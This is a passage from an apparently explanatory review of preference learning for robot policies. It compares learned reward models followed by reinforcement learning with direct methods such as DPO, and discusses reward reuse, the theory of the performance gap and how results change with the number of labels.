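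The contribution of the 100 comparisons is uncertain. The training set had about 200 rollouts, so most appeared in only one pair. Each rollout had 12 possible scores, and a pair was consistent with the expert's preference if at least one score for the preferred rollout was higher than at least one score for the other. Almost any scores that vary from one attempt to the next would meet this condition. Much of what the reward model learned therefore probably came from GPT-5.5 and the written milestones.

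General reward models take this idea further because they need no labels for the new task. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to filter training data, detect failures and train policies with reinforcement learning. *RynnValue* (2026) used a general value model to remove low-quality segments from a multi-task dataset. Training on the remaining data raised the average success rate of imitation learning from 35.0% to 42.5%. Reinforcement learning produced the study's strongest policies but required separate training for each task.

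A reward model can only be reused where its scores remain accurate, which is hardest to ensure for new behaviour. In FDPP's original Push-T experiment, the learned reward was close to zero at places the first policy had never visited. Such a reward can keep a robot out of a forbidden corner, but it can't favour a height of 20 cm over 15 cm if no labelled rollout went above 12 cm. This is why Rho and colleagues kept updating the reward models in their comparison, which loses much of the benefit of reuse. CLIFT's fixed model worked for two rounds on tasks that people had already demonstrated and judged.

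### When reinforcement learning has enough practice

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one generative policy, a flow-based vision-language-action model, on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots. The eight tasks included restocking groceries and brewing tea, and some took three to five minutes per attempt. After a few hours of practice, the model succeeded in 95% of attempts on average. It improved most on the longest tasks, where it could learn from parts of different attempts.

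The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, and people sometimes intervened. The trial therefore supports the last step of the full pipeline but doesn't test the first two. The same algorithm could still learn the wrong behavior from a reward model that predicts preferences badly.

The result can reverse with less computation. *CrossVLA* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. On the one group of tasks tested with both, GRPO did worse than DPO at the available compute budget.

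### Whether thousands of labels would change the ranking

It seems natural that a reward model should fall behind with 50 labels and overtake direct methods with 5,000. Theory supports a more complicated picture. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. They first consider unlimited labels and perfect training, where the outcome depends on what the two networks can represent:

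- If the reward network can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy, both methods find that policy.
- If only the reward network is flexible enough, the full pipeline does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.
- If only the policy network is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well.

A robot policy with only a small share of its weights updated may resemble the second case. A large policy trained with a small reward model may resemble the third. If so, more labels would not put the full pipeline ahead.

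Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error in estimating the reward is at least proportional to $d/n$. A reward model fitted to use few features can reduce this to roughly $k\log d/n$. If three of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is almost 50 times smaller, leaving out constants. Contrary to the usual expectation, this advantage matters most when labels are scarce, because both errors shrink as labels accumulate.

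The analysis covers single responses to a prompt, while a robot's actions also determine what it sees next. The advantage requires a method that searches for a simple reward, and an ordinary network trained on images is not guaranteed to find one. RAPL's gains over a direct reward model suggest that the main difficulty is finding the right features.

Long behaviours create a further problem for reward models, as Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, explain. A label on a segment constrains only the sum of the scores for its steps. Suppose the correct scores for two steps are 0 and 4. A model that predicts 4 and 0 ranks the whole segment just as well, but reinforcement learning that looks at single steps would reward the wrong one. PAWS therefore adds up the learned advantages over each segment and gives every action in the segment the same weight in imitation:

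$$\text{weight} = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the segment's total advantage and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy favours the best segments. In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, this beat existing preference-based methods. Taranovic and colleagues also argue that direct methods such as DPO struggle when labels are few because they have no reward model to capture complicated relationships between steps. Like CLIFT, their method shows that a learned judge can be useful without the reinforcement learning that normally follows it.

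In experiments that vary the number of labels, the benefit of adding more often levels off early. In *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward model trained on 50 pairs of trajectories produced policies as good as those from a model trained on 2,000, and adding labels sometimes made the results worse. The paper suggests that unclear labels mislead the model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested batches of 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels from a vision-language model on four simulated tasks. Batches of 5 gave the worst results, but the larger batches performed similarly to one another.

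In simulation, Tian and colleagues also saw only a slight gain when they doubled the number of scripted rankings for a direct reward model, although they write that more feedback could still produce an aligned policy. None of these experiments used human labels to adapt a pretrained generative policy.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the full pipeline with a direct method on one generative robot policy as the number of human labels grew from dozens to thousands. Time is one obstacle, since 2,000 rankings would take ten days at the pace of RAPL's hardware trials. But many people can judge recorded videos at once. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) collected 8,749 comparisons of robot videos through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, and used them to evaluate policies rather than train one.
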